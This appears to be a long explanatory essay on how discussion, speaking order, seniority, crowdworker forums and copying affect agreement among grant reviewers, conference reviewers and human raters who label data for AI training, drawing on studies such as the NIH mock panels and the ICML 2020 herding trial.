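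Suppose two reviewers score three applications 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 7 and 8. They are always one point apart, so the observed disagreement is 1. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between any two of the six scores, which is 11.8, so alpha is 1 − 1/11.8, or 0.92. Without the weak application, scored 7 and 8, the reviewers are still one point apart, but the disagreement expected by chance drops to 1.33 and alpha drops to 0.25.

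Before the meetings, alpha across all individual reviewers was 0.084. The next table gives the values within panels (averaged over the four) and between them.

| Scores compared | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Before discussion, only those later discussed | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
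| After discussion, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

The procedure partly explains the within-panel figure of 0.665, because the members who score last are expected to stay within a range they have just heard. But the three assigned reviewers set that range, and their agreement also rose steeply.

Between panels, alpha fell from 0.231 before discussion to −0.052 after, but the two figures cover different applications because only the discussed ones received final scores. On those applications, the panels already showed no agreement before discussion (alpha was −0.012), so the fall doesn't show that discussion drove them apart.

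Pier and colleagues' better evidence for divergence comes from the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had put it in the top half, which limited how far apart the first averages could be but not the final ones. Some widening was therefore likely whatever the panels talked about. The safer conclusion is that discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them, much as it did for the paired physicians.

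Agreement was also hard to detect because the applications were similar in quality. All 25 projects eventually won funding, and the panels discussed only those they had scored best. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, tested the effect of such a narrow range on 72 proposals, each scored by three reviewers without discussion. Over the full range of quality, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best proposals, the estimates were low and several were exactly zero. The mock panels' values near zero therefore don't prove that NIH reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones. The narrow range also can't explain why agreement rose within panels, because the applications were just as similar after the discussion as before it.

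### How a four became a five

The researchers searched the transcripts for "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss the scoring rather than the content of the application. They found 71 instances, lasting about half an hour in total, or roughly 5% of the discussion time. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of these and challenged another reviewer's score in the other 15.

One challenge came in the first panel, as the members were about to score an application given the pseudonym Molloy. The three assigned reviewers each announced a 4. The chair began to ask whether anyone would score outside that range, but stopped to say that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that "four is a very high score". A member who had not been assigned the application agreed. The second reviewer changed her score to 5, followed immediately by the third and then by the first. When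 the chair called for the scores again, all three reviewers gave a 5.

The chair appealed to a norm, that work with serious problems doesn't deserve a 4, without pointing to anything new in the application. Within a few lines of transcript, all three reviewers had changed their scores to 5. That left the other members with a range of 5 to 5, and the panel's final score was exactly 50. In another panel, the three reviewers also started from an average of 3.0, but Molloy finished with a 30. Half of that 20-point difference follows from the chair's remark. The other half arose earlier, when the first panel's reviewers moved from an average of 3 to 4.

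The NIH attaches one adjective to each number and deliberately leaves the rest of its meaning to the reviewers, so the chair may well have been right that a 5 suited the criticisms better. But another panel could settle on a different meaning for the same number, and the second panel seems to have done so.

In that panel, reviewer Doug Wolfe had given the Foster application a 4. Debra Burton, who was not assigned to review it, told him that his summary made it sound average, more like a 5. Wolfe agreed that it did, but defended his score by listing the application's strengths. When another member raised a key weakness, Wolfe accepted the point and added that he would go to a 2 if the applicants fixed it and applied again. Burton asked whether he was "encouraging them with a four", and he said yes. So in this panel a 4 could mean a flawed application worth resubmitting, while the first panel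 had treated a 4 as too good a score for an application with serious flaws.

Reviewers also changed their scores because of what others said about the science. Jeff Ma first gave an application called Zhang a 5 and ended with a 3, explaining that Alice Kuntz had pointed out strengths and that he had been too harsh. Kuntz moved from a 1 to a 2. If the application really had those strengths, the discussion worked as intended.

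Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.978. The correlation between score changes and reviewers' explanations of their own scores was only 0.107. These figures come from four panels, and Pier and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. Initial disagreement could also explain the first correlation, since panels that disagreed more at the start would have had more scores to challenge and change.

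The first panel still seems to have adopted a harsher standard through discussion. It had seven of the 15 challenges, and its assigned reviewers' scores for the 11 applications it discussed worsened from an average of 2.6 to 3.55. None of the 11 improved. Scores in the other three panels worsened by about half a point or less. Some worsening is normal, because panels discuss the applications with the best first scores and some of those scores were lucky, but that was true of all four panels.

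### Laughter and the chair

Two years later, the same group looked more closely at how talk about scores leads reviewers to change them. In *Laughter and the Chair*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) examined the five cases in which a reviewer announced a new score immediately after such talk. The paper's subtitle describes laughter and the chair as social pressures that influence scoring.

A joke could let someone tell a colleague that a score is too generous without starting an argument, and laughing along could make it easier to give way. That is plausible, but five cases can't establish it. Laughter may simply be more common when the reviewer already has doubts. (One of the group's examples of a reviewer explaining a score is "So I gave it a four, which was probably generous", which practically invites the challenge.)

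Panel members may not notice the chair's influence. In interviews for *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*, grant panel members all wanted a strong chair, and none thought that the chair had unduly influenced a decision. They probably wouldn't have found the chair in the Molloy exchange overbearing either, since keeping scores in line with comments is part of the job. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 people who had recently served on panels. Of these, 88% considered the discussions fair and balanced, although nearly a third did not find their latest chair effective. One respondent said of members who haven't read the application, "I think people just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more".

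Reviewers can also change their ratings without any conversation. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* describes an anonymous exercise in which 47.1% of reviewers changed their rating after seeing other people's scores. Nobody changed their rating in a control group that could also revise but saw no scores from others.

### What discussion changes in real panels

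No funding depended on the mock panels' scores, so participants could change them without consequence. Most participants who answered a survey found the meetings very similar or identical to real ones, but studies of real panels suggest that discussion usually changes scores less there than it did in the mock panels.

Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, examined 1,395 applications that NIH panels had discussed in one round. The assigned reviewers' average score before the meeting correlated at 0.78 with the panel's final score. (In the mock panels the correlation was about 0.6, though with a much narrower set of applications.) The final score fell within the range of the three initial scores for 80% of applications. Martin and colleagues judged the change in score large enough to matter for funding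 in about 13% of cases.

The scores moved even less in the European Union's Marie Curie program, where three experts score a proposal separately and then meet to agree on a consensus score. Across 24,897 proposals, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found a correlation of 0.957 between the average of the three separate scores and the consensus. The two differed by 10 or more points out of 100 for only 1.5% of proposals. Most groups evidently settled close to their own average, which loses less information than other ways of converging. The program would therefore have received nearly the same scores without the meetings.

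Small average changes can still matter near a cutoff. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) summarizes a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across an assumed funding line, more often downward than upward. Suppose 20 of 100 applications are above the line before the meeting, and discussion moves six of them below it and four others above it. The outcome changes for 10% of all applications, but for 30% of those that would have been funded.

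We can't tell from this whether a second panel would have made the same changes, but two studies did compare panels. In Finland, researchers randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the two panels' scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* compared two panels that received the same written reviews and starting scores. They described the strengths and weaknesses differently and made different scoring decisions on all four proposals that both discussed. One panel included members of the public, which may explain part of the difference. The Finnish result supports the mock panels' main finding, and the study was better designed for comparing groups, but it did not record what anyone said.

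### Learning the scale and learning the lead's taste

Calibration meetings for raters are meant to produce the kind of agreement the mock panels reached. Whether that agreement is good depends on what the raters learn. Suppose a project asks them to mark the better of two answers as slightly, clearly or much better. One rater uses "much better" whenever she feels sure of her choice, and another saves it for cases where the worse answer could harm the user. They need to settle on one meaning, and doing so doesn't change which answer they choose in any pair. But if the lead tells them that the fuller answer is usually better, they will choose a different answer in some pairs.

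Comparing labels from before and after the meeting can reveal movement toward a lead, and it also helps distinguish learning the scale from adopting the lead's judgment. Raters who have learned the scale would be expected to change the strength of their preferences but not the winners. If winners switch toward the lead's choices, someone has to read the pairs to find out whether the lead had good reasons. When a label records only A or B, there are no scale points to learn, so every change is a change of winner.

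The same problem affects alpha. It counts a panel that scores everything one point too harshly as disagreeing, even if it ranks the applications exactly as the others do. The NIH partly corrects for harsh panels by converting a score into a rank among the applications that the same panel reviewed. This would help if the first mock panel had only been stricter, but the panels also disagreed about which applications were better. Here are two that both the first and third panels discussed, with the panel scores put back on the nine-point scale (lower is better):

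| | Abel, before | Abel, after | Foster, before | Foster, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Third panel | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

If these were two chatbot answers, the first panel would prefer Abel and the third would prefer Foster. The panels already disagreed before the discussion, each favoring its choice by 0.6 or 0.7 points. Afterward, each favored its choice by more than 2 points. A developer with only one of these panels would see a strong, shared preference. Not every pair of applications split the panels like this.

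Scale and taste are also harder to separate than the example of "much better" suggests. "Serious concerns rule out a 4" is worded like a definition, but it decides how much weaknesses count against strengths. In a labeling project, a rule that no answer with an unsupported claim can score above 3 would lead raters to score many cautious answers above informative ones. If the developer wants that, the rule belongs in the written guidelines, just as a preference for warm condolence notes would.

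Reviewers can learn the scale without discussing it. *Grant Peer Review* describes an 11-minute training video that explains each value on the NIH scale and defines minor, moderate and major weaknesses, so every reviewer who watches it hears the same definitions. In a 2017 presentation to the NIH, Carnes and Pier recommended warning chairs and the officials who run the panels about "local norming". Pier and colleagues also suggest giving every panel some standard applications as a benchmark, or moving reviewers between groups so that no group develops its own norms, and a labeling company could easily do either.

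### Twenty-five annotators label the same texts twice

Few studies have annotators label the same items before and after a calibration session. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, with 25 people in Poland, including psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Each annotator labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Five people labeled each text.

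In the calibration session, held after the first 30, annotators got answers to their questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. No texts were used as examples, to avoid influencing specific judgments. The annotators could therefore learn what the categories meant without hearing a leader's verdict on any dialogue.

They became faster (5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6) and more certain of their answers. They kept only about 65% of their original technique labels on average, but their agreement hardly improved. Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a significant change. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others.

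Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the annotators, especially the experts, became more competent. The experts did write more detailed answers the second time and listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence. For the technique labels, the evidence comes mainly from AI models. A model given 30 of the later labeled texts as examples scored 0.536 on the main set of dialogues, compared with 0.521 when given 30 earlier ones. A smaller model also scored slightly higher when trained on the later labels (0.275 instead of 0.268).

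The answer key for that test, however, came from the same annotators, who had labeled the main set after the calibration session. If they had picked up a shared habit by then, such as preferring one of two overlapping categories, it would appear in both the later labels and the answer key, so the later labels would predict the key better even if the habit was wrong. Annotators did shift between categories, using "labeling" 46% more often the second time and "liking" 25% less. Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a move from broad intuitions to more specific categories, which is plausible, but they had no independently correct labels to check it against.

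Comparing each annotator's labels with that person's earlier ones can show that people changed, but not whether the session, the practice or a second look at the same texts changed them, since everyone had all three. The design also can't distinguish gains in competence from convergence, although the flat alpha makes strong convergence on the technique labels unlikely.

A second calibration group with its own leader would fill most of the gap by allowing the same comparison within and between groups as in Hofer's study. A third group that practiced without meeting would show what the session added. Markiewicz and colleagues propose adding tasks with objective answers in future work, which would test the remaining possibility that all the groups had learned the same mistake.

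## The ICML 2020 trial: does the first reviewer to speak sway the rest?

In the first mock grant panel, three reviewers changed a 4 to a 5 within moments of the chair's remark. A recording can't show what scores they would have given if someone who admired the application had spoken first. Testing that requires varying the speaking order at random over many discussions. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues did this at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, and found no evidence that reviewers followed whoever spoke first (*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*).

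### Changing who speaks first without changing who takes part

At ICML, three or four reviewers usually read each paper, and each writes a review and scores the paper from 1 to 6. After the paper's authors reply, the reviewers read the reply and each other's reviews, discuss the paper in writing on a website, and may change their scores. The reviewers can't see each other's names. An area chair, who knows the names, oversees the discussion and helps make the final decision.

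Stelmakh and colleagues chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. Each had an average score between 2.7 and 4.5, with at least one score of 4 or more and one of 3 or less. They asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion for 755 papers, and the reviewer with the lowest score to open it for the other 789. If reviewers follow the opener, the first group should end up with higher scores and more acceptances.

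But many conference reviewers never join the discussion. At NeurIPS 2016, a similar conference, reviewers posted a message about only 30% of the papers assigned to them. Asking a reviewer to open the discussion might therefore bring in an admirer in the first group, or a critic in the other, who would otherwise have stayed silent. The first group could then have had more acceptances because more admirers took part, even if the opener swayed nobody.

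The researchers therefore sent a second request for every paper, asking the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so both groups got the same two invitations in opposite order. This seems to have kept participation similar, since the most favorable reviewer joined the discussion of 79% of papers in both groups, and the most critical reviewer joined for 87% in the first group and 84% in the second. The reviewers invited to open the discussion had two days before the other reviewers heard that it was open. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

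Not everyone did as asked. The most favorable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, while the most critical reviewer opened 15% and 59%. The openers' initial scores still differed widely between the two groups.

| | Favorable reviewer asked to open | Critical reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Opener's average initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
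| Change in the average score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Papers were accepted slightly more often when a critic was asked to open the discussion, which is the opposite of what was predicted. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.122). In the version published in 2023, the researchers used a different test and got p = 0.104.

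The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from 8 points lower with a favorable opener to 1 point higher, so any effect in the predicted direction is probably very small. The data are more compatible with a modest effect in the opposite direction, since a trial of this size would miss a true four-point difference slightly more than half the time.

Stelmakh and colleagues consider how a paper might benefit when a critic opens the discussion. Critics who did so raised their own scores by 0.20 on average, and other reviewers may have responded to this softening rather than to the low score. When the researchers limited the analysis to 937 papers whose highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, the gap grew to 21% against 26% (p = 0.079). But average scores still didn't differ between the groups, so the area chairs would have had to pick up any softer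 mood from the text of the messages. The explanation is worth testing again, but the evidence for it is weak.

The scores allow a more precise test than the acceptance decisions. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 5, 4 and 2, an average of about 3.7. If the reviewer who gave the 5 speaks first and the other two move halfway toward that score, the average rises to 4.3. If the reviewer who gave the 2 speaks first and the others move halfway toward the 2, the average drops to 2.8. If all three move halfway toward the average, it stays at 3.7. The spread halves in every case, so only the average shows whom the reviewers followed.

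In the trial, the average score barely moved in either group, as one would expect if reviewers converged on the mean instead of on one person. The difference between the groups was 0.00 points, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.04. Reviewers opened the discussion of 1,140 of the 1,544 papers, and an area chair or nobody opened the rest. Averaged over all the papers, the requests led to openers whose initial scores were roughly 0.9 points higher. An opener who was a full point more favorable therefore raised the final average by about 0.04 points at most.

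The spread of scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, so the reviewers did come to agree more. We can't tell how much the discussion contributed, because the reviewers had also read the authors' reply and each other's reviews since giving their first scores. Every paper was open for discussion, so there was no comparison group without it. Greater agreement also doesn't make the decisions better, as the paired physicians showed.

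The researchers list other limits. They compared only openers who had given the highest or lowest score, so a reviewer with a middling score might have had a different effect. Some papers may not have been close calls, although area chairs later classed 30% of the papers in the trial as borderline, compared with 18% of those outside it. An opener may also have argued for something other than their original score after reading the other reviews.

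### What earlier experiments meant by a first advocate

Psychologists had reasons to expect a different result. In 1987 McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted the group's decision better than the members' combined opinions, surveyed beforehand. This is called the first-advocacy effect. But the people who proposed first chose to do so, and people who volunteer may be more assertive or energetic than the rest, so they might have swayed the group even if they had spoken later.

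Weisband tested this in 1992 by choosing some of the first speakers at random. Stelmakh and colleagues report that these speakers had much less influence than volunteers. But the groups knew the choice was random, so they may not have treated the speaker as a leader. At ICML, the other reviewers didn't know that anyone had been asked to start the discussion, so a reviewer who had been asked looked like a volunteer.

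The older experiments also used a looser definition of influence. Suppose a group discusses a problem until everyone favors the same plan, and then one member proposes it. The first proposal predicts the decision, but any other member would have proposed the same plan, so the choice of speaker made no difference. Stelmakh and colleagues counted an effect only if a different first speaker would have led to a different outcome.

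Another possible reason for the contrast is that ICML reviewers had already committed themselves in writing. The researchers suggest that having a score and a written explanation to defend may have weakened the first speaker's influence on them. Minson, Mueller and Larrick's finding that pairs benefited from making independent estimates before talking is consistent with this. But every ICML reviewer had filed a score, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. The people in the 1987 experiment had also recorded their opinions beforehand, so a private answer may protect against influence less than a written review does.

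The written reviews also meant that the ICML opener revealed little that was new, because the other reviewers could already read what everyone thought of the paper before the opener posted. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiment, by contrast, the second person could see only the first vote.

The trial therefore rules out a large effect of who speaks first among people who have already filed a written score and can read each other's reasons, but not among people who come to a discussion with no recorded judgment. It also provides little evidence about the influence of assertive people, since the researchers chose who spoke first based on scores, or about the influence of rank, since the reviewers couldn't see each other's names.

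### When reviewers can see who is senior

Two years later, some of the same researchers tested the effect of names at a smaller conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. They randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups and let reviewers see each other's names in only one of them (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024, *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*).

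The researchers counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. They then took the papers with at least one senior and one junior reviewer, 242 in each group, and checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. This was the reviewer who gave the highest score if the paper was accepted, or the lowest if it was rejected.

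With names visible, senior reviewers alone were closest for 50% of papers, and junior reviewers alone for 25%. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. Senior and junior reviewers tied on the remaining papers. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of several comparisons in the study. By chance, senior reviewers also had a slightly larger share of the review assignments in the group with visible names (63%, compared with 60%), which could account for some of the difference.

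The people who made the final decisions knew the reviewers' names in both groups, so the difference, if it is real, must have come through what reviewers wrote or how they changed their scores once they knew who their colleagues were. Junior reviewers posted about as often with names visible (0.57 messages per paper) as with names hidden (0.58), so the difference doesn't seem to have come from juniors falling silent. Senior reviewers posted less when names were visible (0.40 instead of 0.49). As with the Danish essay raters, counting who talked most wouldn't have shown who had the most influence.

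Randomized experiments of this kind are still rare. In a survey of trials in working peer-review systems, revised in January 2026, Boudreau describes causal research on the subject as limited.

### Experts who saw invented scores

*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports the 2019 study that Times Higher Education described, which seems to contradict the ICML result. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members (247 according to the abstract) at seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores, such as "2-5", that supposedly came from other reviewers.

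The researchers had invented these scores. A random draw decided whether the whole range was above or below the reviewer's own score, except when that score was so high or low that only one direction was possible. Reviewers saw no names or arguments. They could then change their scores, but the researchers awarded the prizes based on the original ones.

Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of the reviews, and all but one of those changes were toward the scores on the screen. About 87% of the changes were by a single point. Filing a score therefore doesn't stop experts from changing it when they see that others disagree.

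Reviewers changed their scores just as often when the other scores supposedly came from data scientists as when they supposedly came from life scientists in a similar field. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that changing one's view isn't inherently bad and that it is generally good to consider other opinions. That is fair, since the reviewers had good reason to think the scores came from colleagues who had read the proposal. But the scores contained no information about the proposal, so any shift toward them added only noise.

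Both results can be true because the two experiments varied different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues varied whether reviewers saw other opinions at all. At ICML, reviewers in both groups could read all the reviews of a paper, and only the order of the discussion differed. ICML scores moved closer together in both groups, as we would expect if seeing other opinions sways reviewers.

The invented scores were also all on one side of the reviewer's own. A reviewer who gave a proposal a 5 might see only lower scores, so any change would probably be downward. Real reviewers of a disputed paper disagree in both directions. If the admirer lowers their score a little and the critic raises theirs, the average stays roughly the same. ICML openers also faced opposition, because the researchers had invited the reviewer at the other extreme to join the discussion. An opener who faces an opponent has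 much less influence than a seemingly unanimous group.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If this were a general rule, discussion would tend to lower scores. But among the reviewers who opened discussions at ICML, critics raised their scores by more than admirers lowered theirs. One possible reason is that ICML authors could answer criticism before reviewers finalized their scores.

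Reviewers in roughly the top tenth by citations were about 25 percentage points less likely to change a score than those with fewer citations, after the researchers allowed for factors such as confidence and career stage. Women were about 13 points more likely to change a score than men. In the averaging model, a person whose opinion moves less has more influence on the final consensus. Hiding names stops others from deferring to a senior colleague, but that colleague can still hold out while everyone else gives way.

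### Testing the order of speaking in a calibration meeting

For preference labels, the ICML result suggests that asking the lead to speak last is a minor precaution if raters have already recorded their labels and reasons and can read each other's. The result is much less reassuring about a meeting where the lead shows a new pair of answers and explains which is better before anyone else has judged them. Raters in that meeting also know who the lead is and will probably hear from the same person again the next week.

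A developer could run a small version of the trial without an answer key. Raters would first label each pair alone. When they disagreed on a pair, a coin toss would decide whether a rater who chose A or one who chose B opened the discussion. The developer would then count how often the group's final label matched the opener's original label. If the opener has no influence, the two should match about half the time, however popular A is. If they match 55% of the time, having a supporter of A open instead of a supporter of B raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. With 1,000 such pairs, a match rate above about 53% would be hard to attribute to chance.

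Ordinary raters should open the discussions in this test. On pairs where the lead would otherwise stay silent, the developer could then have the lead open half of the discussions and a rater who agrees with the lead open the other half. Both openers defend the same side, so if that side wins more often when the lead opens, the extra wins come from the lead's rank or skill at arguing.

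## Crowdworker forums: influence outside the official pipeline

A developer can't choose who opens a discussion it doesn't know about. Two studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post small paid tasks and workers choose which to do, found that many of these workers were in touch through forums, Facebook groups and phone calls. The site didn't show requesters these contacts, although many of the forums were public. Many raters work from home as separate contractors and never meet, so their labels look independent even when the raters have been in touch.

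### Two maps of the crowd

Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, studied workers on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's in-house equivalent, UHRS. They collected 1,364 surveys in India and the United States and interviewed 118 workers in India. They also posted a Mechanical Turk task that paid 25 cents for placing a pin on a world map, and asked workers how they had found it. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through an online forum and 36.0% through the site's own search. On days when more than 100 people did the task, forums accounted for 55.4% of responses, compared with 21.8% on quieter days.

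A task that fills up quickly may therefore draw many of its workers from the same few forums. A link to a well-paid task is enough to bring them, so they didn't necessarily discuss the answers.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, mapped which crowdworkers communicated with each other. They paid each worker a dollar to choose a nickname, swap nicknames with other workers they knew, and enter the ones they received. They paid nothing extra per contact, so workers had little reason to invent contacts. In August and September 2015, 10,354 people took part, which the researchers consider close to a census of active workers.

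Only 1,389 of the workers (13.4%) had a link to anyone else. Half of these had at most two contacts, but one had 321. 89.9% of the links were through forums, and 994 workers belonged to a single network. In the Reddit group for sharing good tasks, many workers had a link to the same person but not to each other, as in a star network.

The figure of 13.4% may understate how many workers a post could reach. Among workers with no links, 55.5% also used a forum regularly, and someone who reads a thread without swapping nicknames can still follow its advice. But some people visit a forum only to look for work, so forum use doesn't measure shared judgments either.

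### Pay, instructions and answers

Yin and colleagues asked what each linked pair usually talked about. Among pairs of US workers, 83.2% talked about tasks. The listed topics also included requesters, software tools and daily life, but didn't include answers or unclear instructions, so the study can't show how often pairs discussed either. The researchers raise answer-sharing as an open question.

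Tips about pay and warnings about bad requesters affect who does a task but don't directly change how they do it. They can still make a pool less varied, because workers tended to be connected to people from the same country who had similar experience and did similar tasks. If such people recruit each other, their mistakes may correlate even if they never discuss an item.

Advice about instructions has a more direct effect on labels. Gray and colleagues asked workers what they usually did when they didn't understand a task's instructions. About 5% said they asked on a forum or blog, and another 5% said they asked a friend or relative who did the same kind of work. Fareed, a worker in Hyderabad, asked his friend Zafar how to tag images and check addresses in places he had never seen. He had reason to be careful, because even an approval rate in the low nineties shut workers out of most tasks.

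Some people also shared the work itself. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple, passed tasks to each other when they weren't confident of doing them well. Poonam was better at language tasks such as evaluating search queries, which is fairly similar to rating a chatbot's answers. Kali, who worked on UHRS, had her sons help her sort search terms and adult content. If two members of a household label the same item through separate accounts but one of them makes both decisions, the developer counts one person's judgment twice.

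Gray and colleagues note that requesters often take a majority vote to remove individual bias, and warn that this can go wrong when workers' answers are correlated. They give machine learning training data as a case where answers need to be independent.

### Chat channels in AI training work

Both studies are a decade old. Mechanical Turk workers had to set up their own forums, but in AI training work the employer often provides a place for workers to talk. *I Work in Hollywood* is a first-person account by an annotator hired in autumn 2025, who had to join several channels on Slack, a workplace chat program, and a Zoom room during onboarding.

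Some annotators on a project can have more access to the people in charge than others. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which annotators created conversations for a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Seven annotators worked at the same company as the researchers and could reach them through Slack groups, direct messages and video calls. Another 40 worked outside the company and received their instructions through an intermediary, who met the researchers weekly. An outside annotator with an urgent question would have had more reason than an internal one to ask a fellow annotator.

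Raters in commercial projects often have such questions. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, a contractor called Victoria says her onboarding was isolating and lacked human guidance. The article also quotes a Reddit post asking how to pass the job interview at Mercor, a company that supplies raters. The people who replied hadn't gotten a contract either and could see no pattern in who did.

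The nearest thing to a shared judgment comes from contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. One contractor described Slack channels full of posts asking "Is this AI?", and the answer was often yes, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays September 2026 reporting by the news site 404 Media. Some of these projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so a verdict in a channel could reach many people. But this was one person's account, and the posts were about whether a machine had written something, not which of two answers was better.

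These reports show that raters have places to compare judgments, but not that they decide preference labels there. Confidentiality rules may hide some of that discussion. Victoria's contract had confidentiality clauses, and the contractors who spoke to 404 Media weren't allowed to talk to the press.

### How a confident reply becomes a rule

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer the more helpful answer. A user asks for another word for "happy". Answer A gives one word, and answer B gives twelve, with example sentences. A new rater asks in the project channel whether the other eleven count as helpful. The project manager is asleep in another time zone, but a rater named Dan replies within minutes that B wins and that he has labeled dozens of these without a rejection. A month later someone searches the channel for "helpful", finds the thread and tells a newcomer that longer lists win,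 although nobody in charge has ever considered the question.

Dan's clean record is weak evidence. If reviewers approve nearly everything, as requesters did on Mechanical Turk, he would probably have had the same record if he had chosen A every time.

Suppose raters working alone would split evenly on such pairs. If a tenth of them follow Dan, B's share rises from 50% to 55%. If half follow him, it rises to 75%, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives B a lead of 1.1 points even though the raters had no overall preference of their own. Dan's influence may extend well beyond the 10% of workers who asked other people about unclear instructions, because many more may read the reply.

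Gray and colleagues found unofficial rules of this sort, though they were about keeping an account rather than labeling. Platforms didn't fully explain why they suspended workers, so workers circulated their own theories. Akbar, a 19-year-old in Hyderabad, lived close to his friends, but they all used separate internet connections because they feared losing their accounts if they shared one. Raters on OpenAI projects may have to guess in the same way. Guidelines there forbid reviewers to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because raters who know the signs can hide them more easily. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it leaves honest raters to work out from rumor what to avoid.

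*SAM 3* (2025), the paper on Meta's model for finding objects in images and video, describes an official way to handle ambiguous cases. The research team kept a spreadsheet of answers to the labeling vendor's questions about these cases and often added new ones to the guidelines. It also met the vendor weekly and kept a chat thread with it. The team reports that this helped reduce repeated errors, meaning labels that differed from what it wanted.

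A bad ruling in that spreadsheet could spread as widely as Dan's reply. But the people who decided what the labels should mean wrote the ruling, and they know where to find it if they change their minds.

### Detecting raters who copy to save work

Raters may also copy each other to get paid for less work. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, call this non-adversarial collusion because the raters aren't trying to push the result in any direction. One member of a group does the rating, and the others submit the same scores with small changes to avoid getting caught.

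Their data came from a large e-commerce company, where 123 people had rated products from 1 to 10 over 20 tasks. Afterward, 36 of them admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. (This isn't a typical rate, since the company knew of no collusion in the part of the data it kept back.)

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues looked for pairs of raters who departed from the average in the same way. They subtracted each task's mean rating from every rater's score, then compared the raters' remaining differences using cosine similarity:

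similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two raters' differences from the mean on task i. The similarity is 1 if one rater's differences are a positive multiple of the other's, and −1 if they are a negative multiple. The researchers flagged every pair above 0.85.

Suppose four products have average ratings of 6, 5, 7 and 4. One rater gives them 8, 4, 7 and 2. A friend copies those scores but changes one, giving 8, 3, 7 and 2. The two raters' differences from the averages are +2, −1, 0, −2 and +2, −2, 0, −2, so their similarity is 0.96. A third rater who gives 5, 6, 8 and 4 has a similarity of −0.58 with the first.

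The method classified 93.5% of the 123 people correctly. The reported rates imply that it caught 36 colluders, missed two and flagged six other people, some of whom may have copied without admitting it. That makes 38 colluders, although only 36 people confessed.

Copying shifted the average rating on a task by a median of 5.3% and a maximum of 17.9%. Counting each detected group as a single rater reduced the median shift to 0.7% and the maximum to 2.9%.

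Honest raters can produce the same signal as colluders. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues say their method is meant for opinions and may flag people who choose correct answers. It can also flag people with very similar tastes, though the researchers argue that this becomes unlikely when the raters have judged many unrelated products.

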